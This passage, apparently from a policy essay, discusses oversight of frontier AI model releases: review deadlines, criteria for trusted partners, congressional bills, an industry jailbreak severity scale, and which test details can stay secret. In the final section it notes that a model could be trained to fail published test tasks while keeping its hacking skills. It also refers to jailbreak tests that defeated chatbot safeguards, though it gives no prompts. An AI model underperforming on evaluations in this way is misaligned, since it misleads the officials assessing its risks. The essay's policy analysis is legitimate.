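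These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026. Like RAND's analysts during the missile gap debate, they might never see other agencies' evidence, so a centre's contract should guarantee it access to all the relevant evidence and the right to publish a summary.

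Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid could then show that it qualifies, and if officials rejected it, outsiders could ask why. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have early access and that officials have published no criteria for choosing them.

De Mooy would judge any framework by five questions:

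- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do about a wrong decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

Her answer to the question about time is the most demanding. She argues that if officials haven't reached a decision by the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name a law that lets them do so and explain why it applies. This would prevent them from blocking a model by taking too long, but a small team of testers may run out of time on a model that is dangerous. The rule also helps little if officials can use an export-control letter instead, which doesn't require a test, so Congress would probably need to set a standard of evidence for those letters too.

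De Mooy would require officials to tell Congress or an inspector general when they fail to publish, to prevent them from quietly dropping their duty to report. If they repeatedly failed to publish, the review programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.

Two bills in Congress would deal with parts of the problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, so it has the weaknesses of other compute thresholds. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Over time, such reports could show whether official warnings had been too strong or too weak. Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee,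 said one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would be on AI risks.

The industry's own proposal is the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have had to score how much Amazon's jailbreak added to what people could already do, and Anthropic could have disputed that score instead of arguing about whether the jailbreak was "serious". But the companies writing the scale also sell the models, and they might give too little weight to the kinds of jailbreak they find hardest to prevent. Government testers and independent researchers should therefore help set the weights and do some of the scoring.

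### How much can stay secret

Publishing a test's exact tasks could lead officials to understate risks, because a developer could train a model to fail those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills. Companies also have a fair claim to keep their customer lists private, and thieves would learn where to look for an unreleased model if the list of trusted partners were public.

These reasons apply to the tasks, the prompts and the names of some customers, but not to whether a review took place, how long it lasted or what officials decided. De Mooy would publish yearly figures on all three, and announce any restriction promptly with a reason. The GAO has shown that this division can work. It kept secret the prompts that defeated the chatbots' safeguards, but published its test design, its findings and why readers shouldn't use the results to rank the companies.
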